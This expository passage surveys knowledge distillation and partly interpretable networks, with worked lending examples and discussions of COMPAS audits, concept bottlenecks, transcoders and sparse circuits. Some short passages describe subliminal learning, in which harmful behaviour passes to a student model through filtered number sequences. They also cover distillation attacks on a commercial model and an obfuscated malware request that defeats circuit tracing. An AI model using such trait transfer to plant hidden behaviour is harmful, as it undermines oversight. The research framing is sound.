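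Distilled language models also improve without becoming close copies of their teachers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, common-sense and instruction-following tasks. The smallest gained about 10% on arithmetic. Across the students, performance was mostly unrelated to how often they gave the teacher's answer, and on two of the six arithmetic tests, students that agreed with the teacher more often tended to perform worse. Performance was also unrelated to how closely the students' written reasoning resembled the teacher's. The measure of resemblance counted shared sequences of words, but a second measure, based on meaning, gave almost the same ranking.

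The students had still learned from their teachers. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's outputs, the smallest student's score on arithmetic fell from 56% to 6%. A teacher can evidently improve a student greatly without making the student imitate it faithfully. Distillation can therefore produce a small, accurate model that is less useful for studying the teacher.

### Unfamiliar inputs

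A student can match its teacher perfectly on the inputs used for distillation and fail elsewhere. Suppose the lender's distillation data contained no applicants with low income and low debt. An additive student could match the teacher exactly on the other three groups:

probability = 0.20 + 0.70 × income − 0.10 × debt

The student's agreement and R² on those groups would both be perfect. But for the first applicant with low income and low debt, the student would give a probability of 0.20 and refuse, while the teacher would give 0.50 and approve. The lender could not have foreseen this disagreement from the three groups, because they show the effect of debt only at high incomes.

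Stanton and colleagues saw a milder version of this with images. Students trained only on the teachers' training pictures matched a group of five teachers on almost all of those pictures, but on no more than about 85% of new ones. Adding pictures that the teachers had not seen in training tended to raise agreement on new images, but made it harder for students to match the teachers on the training pictures. Adding random noise or pictures of unrelated things, however, lowered both agreement and accuracy.

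Anyone reporting fidelity should therefore measure it on inputs that the student did not train on and that resemble those it will be used on. A bank that distils its model on past applicants and then starts lending in a new region would have to measure fidelity again on applicants there.

### The same answer for different reasons

Agreement also doesn't show whether the two models rely on the same features. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The teacher was 93.8% accurate and its distilled student 90.2%. They divided each photograph that both models classified correctly into patches and applied the same explanation method to both models. They scored how often the most important patches counted in the same direction, for or against the answer. The score was 68% with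 SHAP, 56% with Grad-CAM (which uses activations and gradients from a network's last convolutional layer) and 50% with LIME.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME performed close to random guessing on images, so some of this mismatch may come from the explanation methods rather than the models. Even so, the mismatch doesn't support the common assumption that a student matching its teacher's answers also reaches them in the same way.

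Alharbi and colleagues tried to transfer the teacher's reasons directly by training an extra network to reproduce its SHAP explanations and feeding that network's output to the student. This raised the three scores by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The student also became about a quarter larger and was still a black box.

### Trees that change from run to run

Repeated extractions from the same teacher can produce different readable students, a weakness that fidelity scores do not detect. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained one random forest on each of eight datasets and then extracted a decision tree from it 100 times. The runs differed only in the set of artificial cases that the forest labelled, which was nine times as large as the original training data. On five of the eight datasets, all 100 trees were different.

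This comparison is strict, because the trees had up to 31 conditions and a tree counted as new if a single cut-off changed. But the trees matched their forests about equally well, usually on at least 80% of cases. A lender who extracted one such tree would see a respectable fidelity score but would not know that the next run might put a different feature at the top.

The instability comes from near-ties. When two conditions are almost equally good, chance differences in the artificial cases decide which one the algorithm picks, and that choice affects every condition below it. The remedy is to label more cases until the winner would very probably win again. For two candidate students whose average errors differ by d, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, derive the number of cases needed as

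n > 2 × z² × σ² / d²

Here σ measures how much the difference between the candidates' errors varies from case to case, and z is 1.645 if the user accepts a 5% chance that a new run would reverse the choice. If σ is 0.2, about 2,200 cases are enough when the average errors differ by 0.01, but about 216,000 are needed when they differ by 0.001. Comparing more than two candidates requires even more cases.

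The 2018 paper applied a similar test to every condition in the tree, using up to 500,000 cases for each. The most common tree then appeared in 13 to 86 of the 100 runs, depending on the dataset. In one of the best results, for a questionnaire on severe depression, the extracted tree required answers to at most five of the 88 questions, agreed with the forest about 90% of the time and was the same in 86 runs.

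The 2022 method compares whole students, so it also works for rule lists and formulas. Its trees were smaller, with three levels of conditions, and two trees counted as the same if they used the same features in the same places. On a dataset of breast X-rays, the number of runs that produced the most common tree rose from 44 in 100 to all 100. On another cancer dataset, it rose from 11 to 94.

The rule lists for the X-ray data show what can go wrong without stabilisation. Before stabilisation, the most common list appeared in 21 runs and another list in 19. Afterwards, the second list appeared in 94 runs and the first in only one. A doctor who distilled the model once without stabilisation would have been slightly more likely to get the first list than the second.

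Stabilisation removes only the variation that comes from the artificial cases. If someone retrained the forest on new patients, the best tree might change again. A stable student can also be consistently wrong, as the lender's additive student is.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. Models trained on numbers from a model that had learned harmful behaviour also picked up some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,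 such as 666.

The trait generally did not transfer when the teacher and the student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if a neural network starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one sufficiently small step of imitation, on any inputs, moves it towards the teacher or at least not away from it. The numbers reflected small changes in the teacher's weights, not hidden information about owls that another kind of model could learn, and training on them produced similar changes in a network that started with the same weights.

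Cloud and colleagues' result may seem to conflict with one from Stanton and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. Stanton and colleagues gave students their teachers' initial weights and found that agreement stayed at about 77%. They trained both networks almost from scratch, and the student had hundreds of passes through the data in which to move away from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues made small changes to models that had already finished their main training and tested for one trait.

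A decision tree, rule list or additive model has no initial weights to share with a network, so traits cannot reach it in this way. It can still inherit any bias that shows in the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. If the lender's network gave lower scores to people from one district, a tree that had the district, or something correlated with it, as an input would probably learn to do the same. But if the student is readable, someone can find the condition responsible.

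### Auditing a secret score

In most of these experiments, researchers can run the teacher on any input. Outside auditors often have only past cases and the scores a secret model gave them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation. It requires the scores, some of the features and a record of the outcomes, such as whether each person was arrested again.

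The auditor trains two additive models on the same cases: a mimic model that predicts the secret score and an outcome model that predicts what happened. Because both models are sums of curves for the same features, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic model's curve is higher at a certain age, the secret score seems to rate people of that age as riskier than the outcomes justify. The auditor also calculates a margin of error for each difference to avoid mistaking noise for a finding.

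An auditor can compare the two models only when they are on the same scale. With a risk score used by the Chicago police, for instance, actual risk barely changed with the score below 350 points, then rose sharply above that. For scores like this, the auditor first stretches or compresses the scale to line up with the outcomes.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One score estimated the chance that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, using a simple formula that gave 3, 1 and 1 points for three features. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero weight. Another score came from the Chicago police, who had published 16 features and stated that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex.

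The method can miss whatever its additive models cannot express. Suppose the lender kept its additive student secret and used it to score applicants. An auditor who fitted one additive model to the scores and another to the repayments, both by least squares, would get the same formula twice and find nothing wrong. But the scores would be too low for applicants with low income and low debt, and the lender would refuse them. Adding a term for the combination of income and debt would expose the problem, because its weight would be 0 in the mimic model and 0.30 in the outcome model.

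#### What the comparison found in COMPAS

Tan and colleagues applied the method to ProPublica's records from Broward County. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on how the number of past offences affects risk, and on age between 20 and 70. They differed elsewhere:

| Group | COMPAS score compared with actual outcomes |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 and 19 | Too low. The score treated them as low risk, but their risk appeared to be the highest of any age. |
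| Over 70 | Different, but with few cases to judge by. |
| African American defendants | Too high |
| White defendants | Too low |
| Women | Too high |
| Men | Too low |

Some of these groups were small, with only 3% of the people in the records aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% over 70. The researchers also point out that the outcomes may be biased because of historical discrimination against African Americans. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the score is even less accurate than the comparison suggests.

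The more serious limitation is low fidelity, since the mimic model's typical error was about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest did no better, so the additive form did not cause the error. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data barely reduced it, which suggests that the records lacked some information COMPAS uses.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the records lack a feature that affects both the score and the outcomes. If they do, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to get the same cases wrong. The two models' errors had a small but clear correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and were almost unrelated for the other three scores in the study. The test cannot detect a feature that COMPAS uses but that is unrelated to future arrests, so the records may lack more than the test shows.

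### The dispute over ProPublica's model

ProPublica had earlier fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its terms, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that one model can match another's outputs without using the same features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so an imitation could predict the scores quite well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if race is not an input to COMPAS.

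A small invented example shows how this can happen even with a perfect match. Suppose a secret score depends only on age: 9 points at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40. Half of the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. A linear model with terms for age and group matches every score exactly:

score = 13 − 0.3 × age + 2 × (1 if in group A)

The formula gives 4 for group B at age 30, 9 for group A at age 20, and 3 for group A at age 40, so agreement and R² are both perfect. Yet the model adds two points for belonging to group A, while the secret score does not depend on group. The true effect of age is a curve, and the group term corrects the error from modeling it as a straight line. A model with a curve for age could match the same scores without using group.

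Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, since Rudin and colleagues found signs that its effect of age is curved. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS uses race, not that COMPAS ignores it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She also argues that high agreement is not enough even when the features are right, because an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

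*Distill-and-Compare* avoids part of this problem by using flexible curves. But a feature missing from the records can also make race look important, and the paper's own test suggests that something is missing. The mimic model correctly ignored race in the check on the Chicago score, but this is less reassuring than it looks because those records contained every feature the police said they used.

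Tan and colleagues have a good reason for including race in the mimic model. A model that isn't given race can still learn a racial pattern from features correlated with it, and leaving race out of the audit would only make that pattern harder to find. Their comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that COMPAS scores differed by race in a way that recorded arrests did not, but poor evidence about what the formula contains. It is of some use to a defendant who wants to know whether the scores are fair, but a defendant who wants to challenge how COMPAS calculated a particular score needs evidence about the formula.

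### Limits on distilling commercial models

ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public records request. No such public record exists for most commercial language models, so an outsider who wants to distil one usually has to query it under the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models or to reverse engineer its systems, and Anthropic's terms contain similar bans. A small decision tree that predicts when a chatbot will refuse a medical question hardly competes with the chatbot, but it is less clear whether building the tree counts as reverse engineering. An auditor who misjudges this may lose access to the model.

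Providers tightened their controls in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said it was using systems to detect distillation, sharing information with other companies, and checking accounts for education and security research more strictly. It was also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

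These measures are aimed at competitors but are likely to affect auditors too. An audit can involve many similar queries, which may look like unauthorised distillation. Academics and security researchers are among those who now face stricter checks. If a student matched its teacher badly, an auditor could not easily tell whether the student was too simple or the provider had changed the outputs to make them harder to imitate. Where a provider returns only text, without probabilities, the auditor has to work with hard targets.

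Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the threat of suspended accounts and legal action discourages independent safety research. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Such a promise would help auditors who distil a model to examine it, provided it explicitly covered distillation.

A comparison in the style of Tan and colleagues needs no new queries. A bank that scores applicants with a commercial model will have records of those scores and, a few years later, of repayments. A regulator with the power to demand these records could fit one model to the scores and another to the repayments without asking the provider for access.

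## Networks that are readable only in part

A distilled student either replaces its teacher or is used alongside it. Other methods make part of a network readable and leave the rest a black box. They differ in how much of each decision goes through the readable parts and in how they handle the remainder.

### Training a network to suit its explanations

ExpO, a method from Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, leaves the network opaque but makes it easier for LIME and similar methods to describe. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

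error on the true answers + γ × (misfit of a local weighted sum)

For each training case, the algorithm makes altered copies, runs the network on them, and fits the weighted sum that best matches the outputs. The misfit is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the outputs, and γ sets how much it counts. Training adjusts the whole network. Afterwards, the network makes every decision without using the explanation.

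Suppose the lender trains a network this way, measures error as squared distance from the true repayment rates, and treats all four groups as neighbours. A weighted sum cannot express the interaction between income and debt, so the penalty shrinks the interaction to 1/(1 + γ) of its true size. With γ = 1, the interaction falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the probability for applicants with low income and low debt falls from 0.50 to about 0.46. With γ = 3, that probability falls to 0.44 and the lender refuses these applicants. The explanation improves because the model has become more like a weighted sum.

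Across seven real regression datasets, the penalised networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and sometimes more so. The misfit of their explanations was lower by around a quarter at least, and often by more than half. This fits the Rashomon argument, since training with the penalty only has to find a locally simple network among many that predict equally well.

People also found the explanations more useful. In one study, 54 participants each tried to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. Some of the 11 probably benefited from the ordinary network's bad explanations, because its predicted price could jump unexpectedly into the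 target range. Plumb and colleagues warn that ExpO does not prevent people from deliberately manipulating explanations, or stop explanations from making people trust a model too much.

### Concept layers on a trained network

An ordinary concept bottleneck needs training data with concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the concepts to a trained network. They freeze the network and take the activations of a late layer, called the embedding. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and find the direction in the embedding that best separates them. An image's score for the concept is its position along that direction. They train a sparse weighted sum to predict the answer from the scores.

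A hybrid version adds a residual, a second weighted sum that reads the embedding directly:

answer = (weighted sum of concept scores) + (weighted sum of the embedding)

At decision time, the frozen network, the concept layer and both sums run. The reader can follow the first sum, but not the second sum or the network that produced the embedding.

| Images | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
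|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the model classifies at least 16% of the images correctly only when it uses the residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changes the answer mainly when the concepts alone produce a wrong one, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On one set of skin images, eight concepts were nearly enough without the residual.

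Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the concept part first and fix it before fitting the residual, so anyone can drop the residual and see what the concepts alone predict. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version in which a single weighted sum combines the concept scores and the embedding. Because the scores come from the embedding, training can shift much of the weight between the two with little effect on the answer, so a concept's weight shows little about how much the model depends on that concept. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes one remedy, used in a language model called CB-LLM, which is to remove information about the named concepts from the second channel during training.

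#### Concepts that mean nothing

Good accuracy without a residual does not show that the concepts are real either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive accuracy even with random directions in place of the learned concept directions. With enough random mixtures of the embedding, the final layer can recover the embedding and predict from it.

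The lender's two features are enough to show how. Suppose someone defines "stability" as 2 × income + debt and "ambition" as income + debt. Neither name means anything, but this formula gives exactly the same predictions as the lender's additive student:

probability = 0.425 + 0.80 × stability − 1.05 × ambition

An applicant with high income and low debt scores 2 for stability and 1 for ambition, which again gives 0.975. The explanation is nonsense, even though every step is visible and the arithmetic is correct.

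Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways concept scores can go wrong even without leakage. First, the images used to learn a concept may look different from those in the task. To check for this, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and the more easily it succeeds, the less they trust the scores. Second, when another model supplies the concept labels, its mistakes may follow a pattern. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer learns to do the same. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) avoids outside concept images by extracting concepts from the trained network's embedding. It then has a multimodal language model describe them, though the descriptions still need checking.

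### Sending the hard cases to a black box

The residual in a hybrid concept bottleneck contributes to every prediction. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, divide the cases instead, so that readable models decide most of them and a black box decides the rest. They call the procedure "route, interpret, repeat":

1. A small network, the selector, reads a case's concept scores and sends the case either to a readable expert or onwards.
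2. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's outputs on the cases it receives.
3. For the other cases, the researchers retrain the last few layers of the black box on what the expert could not explain. The result is the residual.
4. The residual becomes the black box for the next round, with a new selector and a new expert.

The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of cases or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. The part of the original network that computes the image embedding stays frozen. Each expert is a small neural network designed so that software can express its predictions as logical rules about concepts, such as a bird's leg colour or belly pattern. The embedding, the selectors and the final residual remain opaque, so a reader can see which rule an expert applied but not why the selector chose that expert.

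| Task and type of original network | Original network | Experts, on cases they cover | Coverage | Experts and residual, on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, ResNet | 88% | 86% | 90% | 84% |
| Bird species, vision transformer | 92% | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| Animals, ResNet | 89% | 87% | 91% | 86% |
| Animals, vision transformer | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
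| Fluid around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

(The medical rows give the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

The whole system, shown in the last column, is 2 to 5 points worse than the original network. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the original network's performance, but that comparison is unfair because the experts' figure leaves out the hard cases and the original network's includes them. The residual does poorly because it receives the hardest cases, on which the original network also does badly. The figures in the first row imply that the residual is right about two-thirds of the time.

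Splitting the cases among experts helps people find and correct errors. For the bird task with a vision transformer, the last two experts take relatively hard cases, so people know where to check the concept scores. Correcting 20 concepts for those cases raised the experts' accuracy from 91% to 96%. In another test, a network used the background to help tell waterbirds from landbirds, and recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. An expert's rule for a misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". The researchers removed the background information from the network and distilled it again, and the new experts scored about 90% on both groups.

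High coverage can still exclude the cases people care about most. If a lender refuses one applicant in ten, a system with 90% coverage could approve people by readable rules and leave every refusal to the black box. Ghosh and colleagues chose their threshold for photographs and medical images. A lender would have to report coverage separately for refusals.

### Converting a network into an exact sum

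For any one input, a ReLU network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant, such as the lender's 0.20 + 0.70 × income − 0.10 × debt when both are high. The 0.20 belongs to neither feature, and in a large network the weights usually look like noise. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced a design that addresses both problems. It has no added constants, and each unit scales its output by how well the input matches the unit's weights:

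output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weights, scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights, and 0 when the two are at right angles. With B = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. A higher B makes a unit respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards recognisable patterns.

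The first B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert existing image networks. They start from the trained weights, delete the constants, raise B to 2 and then train the whole network further. This reached the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch 4.7 times faster for one architecture and 9 times faster for another. The converted network makes the decisions, and each of its outputs is exactly the sum of the input features' contributions, with no residual.

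Even an exact sum of contributions can mislead people about what would happen if a feature changed. For example, suppose a unit with B = 2 and weights of 1 and 0 receives an input of 3 and 4. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The second feature contributes nothing because its weight is 0, but if it drops from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3. The contributions account for the whole output, but they fail Guide Labs' agreement condition because the effective weights depend on the input, and how the network arrives at those weights is still opaque.

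Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, extended the method to language models by converting BERT and similar models while fine-tuning them for a task. Converted BERT lost about 1% of its accuracy on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2% on film reviews. The researchers then ran an erasure test on the explanations, hiding the words marked as most important. The table gives the resulting fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points (a larger fall is better).

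| Texts | Best post hoc method on ordinary BERT | Best post hoc method on converted BERT | Built-in explanation of converted BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The built-in explanations did best in every row. But when a post hoc method explained the converted model, nearly half of the improvement over ordinary BERT remained on news, and more than two-thirds on reviews. Conversion seems to make a network easier to explain by other means too, as ExpO does. Because texts with hidden words are unusual inputs, Wang and colleagues added a test that hid no words. It joined texts from different classes and checked whether each explanation pointed to the right part. On film reviews in this test, a Shapley method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher than the built-in explanation (71.3 against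 70.3).

### Replacement models and their error terms

The largest language models are too expensive for most researchers to retrain, so some build a readable imitation of the layers instead. These models alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic replaced the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its units, called features, resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

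Anthropic freezes the language model and trains only the transcoder. The original model still serves users, and researchers run the replacement model only for study. The replacement has no causal role in the outputs users receive, so by that measure it is a post hoc explanation, though a much more detailed one than LIME's.

On its own, the replacement only roughly matches the original model. For a small model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. The transcoder's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a transcoder with 30 million features built for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

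To study one prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's version, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. The local model then matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms make up any difference, however large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, since each input has its own error terms.

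#### Measuring the share that features explain

Researchers draw the local model as a graph in which influence flows from the prompt through features to the predicted token. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, and nobody can interpret them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two usual scores. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error term. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that is not error, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

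Suppose a feature supplies 80% of the influence on the output, and the prompt supplies 75% of the influence on that feature. Error terms supply the rest in both places. The scores are

replacement = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / 1.80 ≈ 0.78

These are close to the scores of an example graph from Anthropic, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. The gap between the two scores widens as chains get longer. If a chain has five steps and each loses 20% to errors, completeness stays at 0.80 but replacement falls to about 0.33. Cross-layer features shorten the chains, which helps explain why ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, scored 0.78 for completeness but 0.37 for replacement on the same prompt.

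Scores have since improved, at least on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs, and its own scored highest on both measures. The design with the lowest completeness reached 0.889, with a replacement score of 0.578.

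*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, since the score, despite its name, does not measure how well a replacement model runs by itself. The paper tests replacement by comparing the complete models' outputs, because a replacement should be able to explain behaviour on its own, and changes to it should have the same effects as changes to the original. It also found that many transcoder features are really single neurons, which is consistent with recent evidence that most neurons have one main function.

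Complete replacement is still difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, reports a match rate of only about 50% without error terms. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at every position. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of an image generator at once, without error terms, and compares the finished pictures.

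#### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns hides why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. This gap does not come from the error terms, so even a perfect replacement score would not reveal it.

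Error terms are also most common on unusual inputs. In one example, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A monitor for misuse would have to handle this kind of prompt.

The readable part may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged sharply over subsequent layers. They treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses and test individual claims on the original model.

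Similar errors matter in graphs built from sparse autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits whose interpreted parts had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so even this modest result depended on parts nobody had interpreted.

### Networks with very few connections

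In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train a network that is easier to interpret, rather than one that imitates a dense network. After every training step, their algorithm sets all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. No part of the network is frozen during training, and the finished model runs without a readable copy or a residual.

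The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, holding every other unit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

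One circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

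A circuit for nested lists gave better evidence of understanding than a high coverage score, because it let researchers predict an unexpected failure. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

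Most of what these models do is still unexplained. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them in full or in part, taking about a day for each. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some nodes also have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes beyond single tasks and tries to explain each weight separately. It succeeds for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

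Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the strongest models.

#### Bridges to a dense model

To explain dense models that already exist, the OpenAI team trains a sparse model alongside one and connects the two with *bridges*, one before each attention or MLP layer. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs computations that switch from one model to the other partway through, and rewards outputs that match the dense model's. This is close to distillation, except that the sparse student has to match its dense teacher at every layer as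 well as at the output.

The researchers tested bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they changed the activation that recorded a double quotation mark to the value for a single one, then sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on the other task had a weaker effect. In use, the dense model would still make the decisions, so the sparse model is a testable explanation of it, and any mismatch across the bridges is again an error term. The researchers suggest training such sparse models only for narrow subjects, such as deception or refusal, to keep the cost down.

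### How to report coverage

A small residual can decide the outcome. Suppose the lender adds a black box to its additive student to correct the student's errors. For applicants with low income and low debt, the readable student gives 0.425 and the black-box residual adds 0.075. The student supplies 85% of the total, but the lender would refuse these applicants without the residual. Removing the residual changes no decision in the other three groups. The lender should therefore report the residual's share of the score and also that the residual decides the outcome for one of the four groups.

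Coverage figures from different methods are not comparable because they measure shares of different things, so a claim such as "90% interpretable" means little unless the developer states what the percentage is of. Steerling-8B's 87.6% is a share of the contributions to token scores, the 90% in Ghosh and colleagues' stopping rule is a share of cases, and the 0.95 from *CLT-Forge* is a share of influence within graphs whose attention patterns are fixed.

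A residual also limits what an auditor can rule out. Even if the readable part gives no weight to an applicant's district, the residual may still use it. The auditor can say what the readable part contributed, but to claim that the whole model ignores district, they have to change the district and rerun the whole model. This matters most in checking for discrimination, where the important claim is usually that a model does not use a particular attribute.

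Developers should report accuracy with and without the residual on the same cases, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do. They should also give separate figures for refusals, small groups and unusual inputs, because the average can be high even when coverage of all three is poor. If the readable part consists of named concepts, comparing them with random concepts would show how much of the accuracy depends on what the names mean. Switching off the residual is a fair test only if the rest of the model can work without it, which is one reason Guide Labs switched it off at random during training.

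## Whether a distilled student is an explanation or a replacement

Suppose the lender distils its network into a decision tree. If the lender then uses the tree to decide who gets a loan, the tree is an interpretable model that replaces the network. If the lender still uses the network to decide and consults the tree only for reasons to give refused applicants, the same tree is a post hoc explanation. Whether the tree is a replacement or an explanation therefore depends on how the lender uses it.

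Applied to a whole model, the test of causal position is whether the student makes the decisions or describes a teacher that does. Frosst and Hinton meant their soft tree to make the decisions. They wrote that it works "in a completely different way" from the network, and they built it because they thought it wise to give up trying to understand a network through its hidden units. Tan and colleagues kept the teacher as the model that makes the decisions and used additive students to describe it. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, nevertheless counts Frosst and Hinton's tree among the surrogates that help people understand an opaque model. Someone could use the tree that way, but it would then have to meet a different standard.

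A student's role can change over time and differ between cases. If the lender switches from the network to the tree in January, the tree is the interpretable model for this year's applicants. For someone the network refused last year, the tree is at most an explanation of that decision, and possibly a wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues aimed to blur the line between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model. The line in their system is still fairly clear when judged by use, because the readable experts decide the cases they cover and the residual decides the others.

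### What each use has to prove

A student that replaces its teacher in making decisions has to be accurate and comprehensible to the people who rely on it, but it does not have to resemble the teacher. A student used to explain its teacher also has to be comprehensible, but instead of being accurate, it has to match the teacher's behavior, including its mistakes.

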